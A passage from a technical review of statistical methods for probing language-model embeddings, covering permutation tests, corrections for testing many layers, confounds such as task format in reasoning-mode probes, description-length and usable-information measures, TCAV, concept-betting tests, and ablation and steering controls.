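The corrected test uses accuracy per maze, for which chance is 50% in every row. It averages accuracy within each family of related mazes, subtracts 0.5, and builds the null distribution by randomly flipping the signs of the resulting values. The flips are valid because the choice of which maze in a pair has X as its answer is arbitrary, and swapping the answers would turn every correct prediction into an error. In 5,000 null datasets per scenario, the corrected test rejected 2.46% of the time for independent guesses and 2.24% for opposite ones. Both rates are consistent with the intended 2.5%, given the simulation's standard error of about 0.2 points. Sion made the correction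 before recording the activations for this experiment.

The study also shows why positive controls matter. As a control, the probe had to identify the first state on the chosen branch, out of 12 candidates, with at least 80% accuracy. On the first dataset it reached only 39.9%. Its 47.9% accuracy on the rejected branch was therefore little evidence about the model, and Sion classed that result as inconclusive. With more data and a better layer, accuracy on the control rose to 88.6%, and the probe identified the continuation of the chosen branch 75.6% of the time. For the rejected branch, accuracy was 52.1% in the condition that best excluded shortcuts (95% interval 48.0–55.7%, p = 0.18).

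The controls show that the probe can detect strong signals, but they don't show whether it can detect weak ones. Judging by the width of the interval, this test would have had at least 80% power only if the true accuracy was about 55.5% or higher. Sion estimated that a new test with 600 families would have about 35% power to detect an advantage of two percentage points, and decided not to run it. By the same estimate, 80% power would require about 1,900 families.

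### Testing many layers

A researcher who tests 40 layers at the 0.05 level has many chances of a false positive. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be

$$1-0.95^{40}=0.87 .$$

Neighbouring layers have similar embeddings, so their results are not independent. If the test statistics are Gaussian and any two have a correlation of 0.9, the probability of at least one false positive falls to about 16%. The average number of false positives is still two, so when they do occur, they tend to occur in many layers at once. A long run of significant layers can therefore come from a single accident of sampling, even though it may look like convincing confirmation.

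Three corrections are common:

| Method | Rule for 40 layers | What it keeps to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Reject if $p\le0.05/40=0.00125$ | Chance of any false positive |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/40$, and reject the $k$ smallest | Average share of false positives among the rejections |
| Maximum statistic | Reject if the statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of the maxima from shuffled data | Chance of any false positive |

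The Bonferroni correction is valid however correlated the layers are, but it is conservative when the correlations are high. Holm's version has the same guarantee and slightly more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false-discovery rate and is more lenient than Bonferroni. Suppose ten of 40 layers have p-values of 0.01 and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni rejects none of them, while Benjamini-Hochberg rejects all ten, because 0.01 is below 0.05 × 10/40 = 0.0125. The guarantee holds for independent tests and many kinds of positive correlation. The method suits broad searches where a few false positives are tolerable. For example, *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026)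 used it across 416 brain regions when comparing how well different model layers predict brain activity. It is less suitable when a paper's main claim depends on one layer, since that layer could be a false positive.

The maximum-statistic method accounts for the correlations. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes it for brain images. The analyst shuffles the labels, computes the statistic everywhere and records only the largest value. For embeddings, the analyst uses the same shuffle at every layer. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the cut-off falls from 3.0 standard errors under Bonferroni to about 2.3, which raises power from about 41% to 70% for a layer with a real difference that averages 2.8 standard errors. The statistic must have a similar scale at every layer, or most of the maxima will come from the noisiest layer. Accuracy usually does, but a raw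 MMD does not.

The maximum-statistic method also needs fewer shuffles than Bonferroni correction. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) ran 120 permutation tests with a Bonferroni cut-off of 0.01/120, which a test can reach only with at least 11,999 random shuffles. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe beat all 200 shuffled runs at every layer from 16 onward, for a p-value of about 0.005 at each layer. Bonferroni correction for more than ten layers would raise that above 0.05. If the best layer also beat the highest score across layers in each of the 200 shuffles, the maximum-statistic method would give it a corrected p-value of about 0.005.

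Small samples similarly limit how low a p-value can be. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) uses a signed-rank test, whose p-value for $B$ inputs cannot be lower than $2^{-B}$. With 13 inputs, the test could reach the paper's Bonferroni cut-off, but it needed about 70 to detect one example effect half the time.

Sometimes there are too many possible analyses for Bonferroni to be useful. According to *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026), correcting for every way to put $N$ points into $K$ clusters means dividing the cut-off by $K^N$, which leaves little power. The selective tests described earlier work better in this case.

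### Choosing the best layer

Correcting a p-value for multiple tests does not correct the effect size. Suppose 40 independent probes are no better than guessing, and each is tested on 200 sentences. The best will typically score about 57.6%. If the researcher reports only that probe, readers will think the probe found a weak signal.

Robbani (2026) faced this problem on a larger scale in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, which examined 1,024 attention heads (small components within the layers) in Mistral-7B. For each head, the study compared the distances between demographic groups with the differences between their survey answers. With shuffled groups, the 95th percentile of the best head's correlation was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of group. For groups defined by age and party, the best real correlation was 0.74, with a corrected p-value below 0.0005. When Robbani chose the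 head on one part of the data and scored it on another, the correlation was 0.59 to 0.63. For race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. The maximum-statistic test showed that both relationships were unlikely to be due to chance, but estimating their sizes required separate data.

The inflation is often much smaller. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter. For each test fold, they chose one of 12 layers using the other folds. Taking the highest accuracy across layers instead would have raised their results by only 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. Sadeghi and Becker also found that choosing a probe direction on one held-out split and evaluating it on another hardly changed their results. Both studies had few layers and many examples, whereas Robbani had 1,024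 heads and an average of about 28 groups per comparison. Separate selection takes little extra work, so it makes sense to use it by default.

The data used to choose a layer need not have the same labels as the main test. Sion first picked a layer by its accuracy on the rejected branch. The accuracies were all near chance, so the choice was mostly noise, and the layer did badly on the positive control. Sion then picked the layer that did best on the positive control, using 100 separate families. This found a layer that the probe could read well, without favouring a positive result on the main question.

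### Task format or reasoning mode?

Correcting for the number of tests does not remove confounds. The DNA simulation included uninformative units whose patterns tended to appear together with those of informative units. When samples were large, testing each unit separately with a Bonferroni correction produced at least one false rejection in almost every replication. The uninformative units were correlated with the target, so these rejections were errors only if the question was whether a unit added information about the target beyond the other units.

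Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, studied a confound that coincides perfectly with the label. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three datasets: LogiQA 2.0 for deductive reasoning, ARC-Challenge for inductive and αNLI for abductive (finding the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe predicted the reasoning-mode label with 100% cross-validated accuracy (permutation test, p < 0.0002).

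Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of format from the embeddings. They used ridge regression to predict each embedding from its source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction, a procedure called residualising, and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, roughly chance for three classes. They concluded that format explains the entire separation.

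This conclusion doesn't follow, because source and reasoning mode are the same variable here. Every LogiQA problem is labelled deductive, every ARC problem inductive and every αNLI problem abductive. A regression on source therefore predicts roughly the mean embedding of each class. Subtracting these predictions leaves three classes with nearly equal means, so by the theorem from *LEACE*, a linear probe can barely tell them apart.

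If the model encoded reasoning mode perfectly and ignored format, residualising would remove that encoding along with the class means, and accuracy would fall to chance. Accuracy would also fall to chance if the model encoded only format, so the 33.5% result is not evidence for either case.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the source may remove genuine signal, and they suggest removing only option count and response length in future work. That would be a fairer test but probably not a decisive one, because LogiQA and ARC both have four options per question and a probe still separated them almost perfectly. The two datasets also differ in vocabulary and subject matter, and residualising on option count and response length would leave most of those differences in place.

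One of the study's checks seems to have gone wrong. A classifier given only the number of options had an accuracy of 33.3%, which Sahoo and colleagues present as evidence that option count partly separates the classes. But αNLI has two options and the other datasets have four, so a working classifier should get every αNLI problem right and half of the others, for an accuracy of 66.7%. One would expect 33.3% if the feature had the same value for every problem. The check was in effect a positive control, so its failure is a reason to inspect the code that recorded the options.

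They also compared the model's written solutions with descriptions of the three reasoning modes. The closest description matched the intended mode 42.5% of the time, and they took this as a sign that the model's strategy is largely uniform. The effect is small, but with several hundred solutions it is about five standard errors above chance. Differences in either subject matter or reasoning could explain it.

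A probe for the source dataset also had 100% accuracy, so perfect accuracy on the reasoning labels is not evidence of separate reasoning modes. With these 750 problems, we can't tell whether the reasoning probe detects different reasoning modes or different source datasets.

### Removing a partial confound

Residualising can work when the confound and the label only partly overlap. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) defines a confound as a variable that is not of primary interest, correlates with the label and affects the data. Its example is predicting gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size.

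Snoek and colleagues found that regressing out brain size on the full dataset before cross-validation biased accuracy downward, and in some analyses it fell significantly below chance. An extreme example is subtracting each class's overall mean from its embeddings. If a class's training examples then average slightly to the left of that mean, its test examples must average to the right, so a classifier learns to expect them on the wrong side. With 50 equally variable dimensions, 100 sentences per class and five folds, a nearest-mean classifier would be right only about 16% of the time, even if the classes were identical to begin with. Snoek and colleagues found that the bias disappears if the analyst fits the regression on the training folds and applies it to the test fold.

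They also tried discarding examples until brain size no longer correlated with gender. This biased accuracy upward, because the discarded examples tended to be hard to classify. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* checked such corrections by also testing whether the scans still predicted sex and recruitment site, and whether sex and site alone predicted alcohol misuse. The same checks would work for embeddings, with text length or source in place of sex and site.

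Fitting the regression within folds would not fix the reasoning study, because even a correct regression removes the label along with the confound when the two are identical.

### Designs that can separate the explanations

The better solution is to collect data in which the concept and the confound vary separately. Matched pairs do this by keeping everything but the concept as similar as possible. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), each of 16 pairs contains two versions of a task, one worded as a user's request and the other as a test or benchmark. The two versions match in style, length and topic. A probe trained on these pairs could still rely on words like "benchmark", so it needs testing on prompts without such words.

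Sion needed matched pairs because an earlier version of the maze task had only two states at the relevant depth, so knowing which one was on the chosen branch revealed the other. A control that worked by elimination got both mazes right in 81.8% of pairs, against 68.8% for the probe, and more data could not have distinguished the two strategies. In the later pairs, both mazes had the same model choice and the same vectors for the two candidate states, but different correct answers. A decoder that used only the choice and those vectors would give the same answer for both mazes and so be right exactly half the time.

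When a confound almost coincides with the label, a researcher can add examples in which the two differ. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a probe for whether a model answers correctly. If the wrong answers all concern events after the model's training data ends, the probe may only be detecting recent dates. The study therefore added obscure questions about earlier events, which the model also gets wrong, and tested the probe on the earlier events alone.

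A crossed design includes every combination of concept and confound. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied it to probes that are supposed to detect whether a model is being evaluated. These usually learn from benchmark questions and casual user requests, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova added casual evaluation prompts and user requests rewritten as benchmark questions. The figures are the shares that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

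| Prompts | Usual training | Crossed training |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User request, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User request, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe clearly follows format. It is less clear that the crossed probe learned the concept of evaluation, because the casual evaluation prompts all come from one dialogue dataset. A flat boundary can almost always divide four compact clusters in a high-dimensional space into any two groups, so a probe could learn which datasets count as evaluation without learning any general concept. One check would be to train a probe on an arbitrary grouping, with the first and third rows of the table against the second and fourth. If that probe did equally well, the crossed probe's accuracy would be weak evidence that it had learned the concept.

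Applying the probe to new datasets is a stronger test. The crossed probe classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation, which suggests that it had not learned a general concept. But these prompts resemble ordinary harmful requests, so a model might reasonably treat them as real.

For reasoning modes, a crossed design would need deductive, inductive and abductive problems from every source, with the same number of options and similar subjects. A probe trained on one source and tested on another could not then succeed just by recognising the dataset.

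If the data already exist and the confound overlaps only partly with the label, a good option is stratified shuffling, which shuffles labels only among examples with the same value of the confound. Suppose one dataset has 80 hateful and 20 harmless tweets, another has 20 and 80, and the datasets differ by two standard deviations along some direction. Even if hatefulness has no effect on the embeddings, the class means will be about 1.2 standard deviations apart. If labels are shuffled across all 200 tweets, that gap is six standard errors from zero. Shuffling within each dataset preserves the 80/20 mix, so the shuffled gaps also centre on 1.2 and the real gap is typical of them. The uneven mix reduces power, so these 200 tweets give about as much power as 128 from a balanced design.

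Stratified shuffling gives a p-value of 1 on the 750 reasoning problems. Each dataset contains only one label, so shuffling within datasets changes nothing and every shuffle ties with the original.

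## Separation tests, probes and whether the model uses the concept

Even a well-designed test with no confounds shows only that the embeddings of two classes differ. A researcher may also want to know how easily the concept can be recovered, which direction encodes it, or whether the model's output depends on it. Answering all of these questions takes more than one method. The data column below is a rough guide for the toy model in 2,880 dimensions with class means $2\sigma$ apart.

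| Method | Detects | Can miss | Data needed | Direction or prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance index | Compact clusters, unequal spread | Clean separation along a few directions | About 100 per class, with shuffling | Neither |
| Mean test | Different class means | Differences in spread or shape | About 100 per class | A direction (the gap between the means) |
| Kernel test | Any difference, with enough data | Subtle differences in low-variance directions | About 100 per class, often far more for differences in shape | A score for single inputs (the witness function) |
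| Probe accuracy | A boundary that works on new inputs | Patterns the classifier cannot learn | About 180 per class to detect the gap, thousands to approach the best accuracy | Predictions, and a direction if linear |
| Description-length probe | How easily a probe learns the label | Patterns the classifier cannot learn | Usually thousands | Same as the probe |
| Intervention | An effect of the embedding on the output | Concepts that the model also encodes elsewhere | Often hundreds of inputs, and access to the model's internals | Needs a direction to start with |

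### Description length

Two probes can be equally accurate even if one had to learn much more than the other. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. Alice has embeddings and labels, Bob has only the embeddings, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as short a message as possible. If both have the same trained probe, the labels cost

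$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

bits, where $p(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A label with a probability of 50% costs 1 bit, and one with 99% costs about 0.014 bits.

Bob does not have the trained probe, so its cost has to count too. The online code handles this by sending the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without any probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

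$$L_{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after $t_i$ examples. A probe that learns quickly gives a short code. The alternative, the variational code, charges for the weights directly:

$$L_{\text{var}}=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\Vert\,\alpha)-\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i}\log_2p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

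Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term is large if the probe needs many precisely set weights.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, which has a control version that gives every word a random tag. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 of ELMo contains context-free word embeddings.

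| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags, but encoding those tags takes a much longer code. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in 8 of 10 probe designs, while ranking them by code length always gave the right one.

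But the labels guarantee part of this success. Random tags follow no pattern across words, so Alice has to send the full information in the tag of every new word. With roughly 40,000 distinct words and about 4 bits per tag, the control task would need at least 160 kilobits on average with any embeddings. A second experiment by Voita and Titov is more informative because it keeps the labels fixed and randomises the weights above ELMo's word embeddings instead. Part-of-speech accuracy in the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. Training had made the tags considerably easier to learn, which is hard to see from accuracy alone.

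### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a weakness of Shannon's mutual information, which ignores how hard information is to extract. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, though it is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Their remedy is to fix a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, such as linear probes, and define

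$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest expected loss that the predictor family $\mathcal V$ can achieve in predicting $Y$ with the embedding $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest it can achieve without $X$. The usable information is the difference, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$. It equals mutual information if $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, and it is proportional to $R^2$ for linear regression with fixed Gaussian noise.

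In the earlier example, class A lies at −3 and +3 and class B lies at 0. The position determines the class, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The class means are equal, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If the network's next layer takes the absolute value, A moves to 3, B stays at 0, and the usable information for linear probes rises to 1 bit. Processing can never increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information, which is why a concept can become more decodable in later layers.

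Xu and colleagues also bound the error of estimates from a finite sample, but the bound is weak for small samples. For linear regression with inputs and targets of length at most 1, the bound guarantees an error below about 2.2 nats with 90% probability when there are 200 examples, yet the usable information in that setting cannot exceed 0.5 nats. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 nats would take about 100,000 examples. Actual errors are probably much smaller than these worst-case figures.

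Usable information describes how well the best probe in the family would do with unlimited data, while description length also reflects how hard that probe is to find. Both ideas are still in use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses usable information to compare the representations of different networks, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description-length probing.

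### When to use a test and when to use a probe

The main argument for a direct test is that it needs less data than a test of a probe's accuracy. Both can control false positives. A direct test also doesn't require choosing a classifier, but it does require choosing a kernel and bandwidth, which limit the test much as the type of classifier limits a probe.

Probes are more useful than separation tests in practice. A probe can label new tweets for a content filter, which a p-value cannot do, and its accuracy is easy to interpret. A linear probe also gives researchers a direction that they can remove or amplify to see how the model's behavior changes.

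A mean test also gives a direction, but that direction can be inaccurate even when the result is significant. In the toy model at $\delta=2\sigma$ with 100 sentences per class, the test usually detects the gap, but the estimated direction has a typical cosine of only 0.25 with the true one, so most of it is noise. A probe trained on the same 200 sentences has the same difficulty. With a few hundred examples, it therefore makes sense to test for a difference and postpone claims about its direction. A probe is usually the better choice when there are thousands. Neither method protects against confounds such as the source dataset in the reasoning-mode study.

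### The encoding probe

Accuracies for different concepts are hard to compare. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the phone (the speech sound) with 70.3%, but the two tasks have different numbers of classes and different difficulty. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe is a ridge regression that predicts the embedding from several sets of features at once, here acoustics, phonetics, speaker identity, grammar and word meaning. The score is the unexplained variance,

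$$UV=\frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}}=1-R^2 .$$

They then leave out one set of features, refit the regression and record how much $UV$ rises. All the concepts are now on the same scale, and the increase measures only what the other features cannot explain.

The features' contributions did not follow the ranking from the ordinary probes. In the basic wav2vec2 model and in a version trained to transcribe speech, acoustics and phonetics each contributed more than speaker identity at every layer. In a version trained to identify speakers, speaker identity accounted for almost everything the features explained in the top layers, although an ordinary probe could still decode phones there. In BERT, grammar and word meaning each contributed independently, and word meaning contributed more.

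The small contribution of speaker identity may understate its role, because pitch and other acoustic features already describe a voice and can stand in for the speaker label when the analyst removes it. Shen and colleagues also removed feature sets in pairs, which helps to reveal such overlap. They caution that a set's contribution depends on its richness and number of dimensions.

Explained variance is also a poor guide to subtle concepts. In the toy model at $\delta=5\sigma$, the class label explains only about 0.2% of the variance in 2,880 dimensions, yet the best linear probe is 99.4% accurate. An encoding probe would rank this concept near the bottom because it measures how much of the embedding a concept accounts for, but a later layer can still use a direction with little variance.

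### Sensitivity to a concept

Neither kind of probe shows whether a concept affects the output. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a linear probe with the model's yes-or-no answers from the same run and finds that the embeddings can encode the direction of cause and effect even when the answers don't express it.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a test of sensitivity called TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", they train a linear classifier to separate one layer's embeddings of striped images from those of random images. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, $v$, is the concept activation vector. Let $h(z)$ be the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the embedding $z$. The sensitivity for one image is the directional derivative

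$$S=\nabla h(z)\cdot v,$$

which is positive if a tiny step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images with $S>0$.

Any set of images produces a vector, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with the same concept images and new random images. They then compare the resulting scores with 0.5 using a two-sided t-test, with a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses.

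A meaningless concept can pass this test, because every run uses the same concept images. Suppose the "concept" is a fixed set of 50 random photographs, and each run compares it with 50 new ones. Suppose also that the vector is the difference between the two means and that every zebra image has the same gradient, so each run scores 0 or 1. If the mean of the fixed photographs is one standard error above the average along the gradient, 84% of runs will score 1. Across many such concepts, the average score is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and with 500 runs the t-test rejects a mean of 0.5 about 90% of the time. This figure would change if gradients varied between images, but more runs would not solve the problem. A better test would apply the whole procedure to many random "concepts" and count how many have an average score at least as far from 0.5 as the real concept's.

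The score is also unstable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ random examples. In most of their experiments, though, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling. They attribute this to inputs whose sensitivities are so close to zero that tiny changes in the vector flip their sign. If an input's true sensitivity is 1% of the noise from a single random example, its estimated sensitivity is positive 57% of the time with 300 examples and 84% with 10,000. The chance stays at 50% for every $N$ only if the true sensitivity is exactly zero, but this distinction hardly matters at realistic sample sizes.

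Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the score over many runs with modest random sets, or using one large set if the aim is a stable direction. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, object to dividing the examples among runs. They keep one vector and replace the yes-or-no vote with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $\alpha$ sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. An input with almost no sensitivity then counts as about one half, which addresses the cause of the instability more directly than averaging over runs. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) had earlier averaged the sensitivities themselves instead of their signs.

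Even with these changes, TCAV results still depend on the layer. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that the concept "cross" appeared to have a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next. The vectors in the two layers probably capture different components of the concept, so a TCAV result applies only to the layer tested.

### Betting on a concept

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, ask whether a model's prediction depends statistically on a concept. They work with image models such as CLIP, in which the text encoder can turn the word "stick" into a concept vector. The dot product of that vector with an image's embedding is the amount of "stick" in the image. They test three null hypotheses:

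- The prediction is independent of the amount of the concept.
- The prediction is independent of it once the amounts of all the other listed concepts are known.
- For one particular image, fixing the amount of the concept does not change the distribution of predictions, given a chosen set of other concepts.

Each test is a betting game against the null hypothesis. The bettor starts with wealth $K_0=1$ and stakes a fraction $v_t$ on each round:

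$$K_t=K_{t-1}(1+v_t\kappa_t).$$

The payoff $\kappa_t$ lies between −1 and 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the payoff averages zero, so the expected profit is zero and the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The test therefore rejects at the 0.05 level as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

For the first hypothesis, each round swaps the concept amounts of two images. An HSIC-based function learned from earlier rounds then scores how well predictions and amounts fit together in the real pairs and in the swapped ones. The bettor wins when the real pairs score higher. If predictions and amounts are independent, swapping makes no difference on average.

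The analyst can check the result after every round without inflating the false-positive rate, and stronger dependence usually leads to rejection sooner. If half the wealth is bet each round, the test rejects after 17 rounds with a constant payoff of 0.4 and after 62 with a payoff of 0.1. Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by importance using the number of rounds to rejection. To test $m$ concepts while controlling the false-discovery rate, they raise the first threshold to $m/\alpha$, the second to $m/2\alpha$, and so on. For 20 concepts at $\alpha = 0.05$, the first two thresholds are 400 and 200.

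Voita and Titov's online code can serve as the same kind of test. If the labels are independent fair coin tosses under the null hypothesis, a code that saves $s$ bits over one bit per label corresponds to a wealth of $2^s$. Encoding the labels of 200 tweets in 195 bits therefore gives a wealth of 32, which is enough to reject the null at the 0.05 level.

A model's predictions can depend statistically on a concept that the model does not use. If two embedding coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, the predictions of a classifier that uses only the first will also depend strongly on the second. The conditional test can remove this effect if the first coordinate is on the list of concepts, but users may not know what to list. The test also requires the distribution of each concept given the others, which Teneggi and Sulam estimate from data. A rejection shows that the concept carries information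 about the prediction that the other listed concepts do not, but confirming that the model uses the concept requires changing the embedding.

### Removing a direction

The simplest such change deletes a direction. Given a probe direction $\hat w$ of length 1, projection replaces each embedding $h$ with

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w,$$

and the model continues from there. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an early version by Elazar and colleagues, who located a feature with a linear probe, removed it and measured the change in the model's performance.

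Removing any direction with a lot of variance might damage a network, so the drop in performance from removing a probe direction needs a baseline. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared each probe direction with 200 random ones whose variance in the embeddings was within 20% of the probe direction's. Removing the probe direction did more damage than removing any of the 200, for a p-value of about 0.005. A probe trained on standardised coordinates must first be converted back to the original scale, or the projection will remove a different direction.

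Even so, removing the probe direction did not erase the target. This can happen with two coordinates. Suppose the class means differ by 3 in both, and the standard deviations are 1 and 3. The best linear probe mostly uses the less noisy coordinate and is 94% accurate. After that probe's direction is removed, a newly trained probe is still 67% accurate. Removing the direction between the class means instead would have made the means equal and left linear probes with nothing to use. A small effect after removing a probe direction is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the concept, since later layers may recover it from what remains.

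There is also evidence that probes and models often rely on different features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) decomposed a truth probe with a sparse autoencoder and removed features that mattered only to the probe, features that also affected the model's behaviour, and random features. A feature's alignment with the probe did not reliably show whether the model used it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the features behind a probe's score largely differ from those that drive the generated text.

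High probe accuracy does not guarantee that a concept will pass a test of whether the model uses it. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to tell whether a Python keyword was doing its normal job or only appeared in text such as a comment. Accuracy was 97.6–99.7% at every layer. Wilam then switched off the neurons specific to each concept and compared the effect with switching off the same number of random neurons. Of the seven concepts in the reported results, four passed clearly, two were marginal, and "break" failed because the random neurons had a larger effect.

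The largest of these effects, for "import", was also small. Switching off the concept's neurons changed the log probability of the target by 0.054 more in normal code than in the comparison prompts, a relative difference of about 5%. Wilam reports each effect at the layer where it peaks, so a fair comparison would also measure each random set at its own peak layer. The clear passes might well still pass under that comparison, but the marginal ones might not.

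### Steering against random directions

Steering adds a vector to the embedding instead of removing one:

$$h'=h+c\,\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is the concept direction and $c$ the size of the push. If adding a "positive sentiment" direction makes the text more positive, the direction affects the output. A sufficiently large push in any direction could also change the output, so the natural control is to repeat the experiment with many random directions and the same $c$. The permutation formula then gives a p-value, with random directions in place of shuffles.

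This test is fairly easy to pass because random directions in 2,880 dimensions are almost perpendicular to the concept direction. A random vector of the same length as the concept vector typically moves the embedding only about 2% as far in that direction. Any vector that changes tone, topic or formality might therefore beat the random ones on sentiment. Vectors for other concepts are harder controls, as are vectors computed in the same way from shuffled labels, which tend to follow the main directions of variation.

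Pushes of equal length can also disturb the embeddings by different amounts. A push of $5\sigma$ is five standard deviations along an ordinary direction, where the standard deviation is $\sigma$, but 50 along a direction where it is $0.1\sigma$. A good experiment would also match controls on how unusual the resulting embeddings are and check that the text stays coherent.

### Can separate features be changed separately?

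A concept direction can pass such a test and still change other concepts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, studied this in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B using sentences from an artificial grammar, which let them control how strongly two concepts were correlated. Each sentence was labeled for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They used 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

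Mueller and colleagues trained several types of sparse autoencoder and first examined how their features related to the concept labels. Most features predicted only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from the features almost perfectly. But each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy. Based on these results, the researchers expected that steering a feature would mainly affect the concept it predicted.

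They then took the feature most correlated with each concept value, set it to five times its maximum activation in the training data, and used probes on the final layer to measure the change in every concept's log-odds. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change in concept value $j$ after steering the feature for value $i$. Selectivity is

$$\text{selectivity}_i=\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j|\Delta_{ij}|},$$

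where the sum leaves out $i$ and all other values of the same concept. Independence is the corresponding ratio for one concept value under the steering of different features. The means below are for a correlation of 0.1 between the chosen pair of concepts:

| Autoencoder | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
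| Top-K | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Trained on differences between paired sentences | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. The four concepts have 11 values in total, so if all are counted, the sum contains seven to nine side effects, and indiscriminate steering, with equal effects on every value, would give a selectivity of only 0.11 to 0.14. On that count, the intended effect is about twice the average side effect at a selectivity of 0.25, and six to eight times as large at 0.84. Some features exceeded these average selectivities, reaching up to 1.29 at a correlation of 0.9. Stronger correlation did not consistently make the side effects worse.

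The effect of steering two features at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects ($R^2$ of 0.98 to 1.00). Mueller and colleagues conclude that the features occupy separate subspaces but are not selective. The evidence for separate subspaces seems weaker than the evidence for side effects. The autoencoder's decoder is linear, so the two steering vectors add, and if the later layers respond roughly linearly, their effects add too, even if both features push in the same direction.

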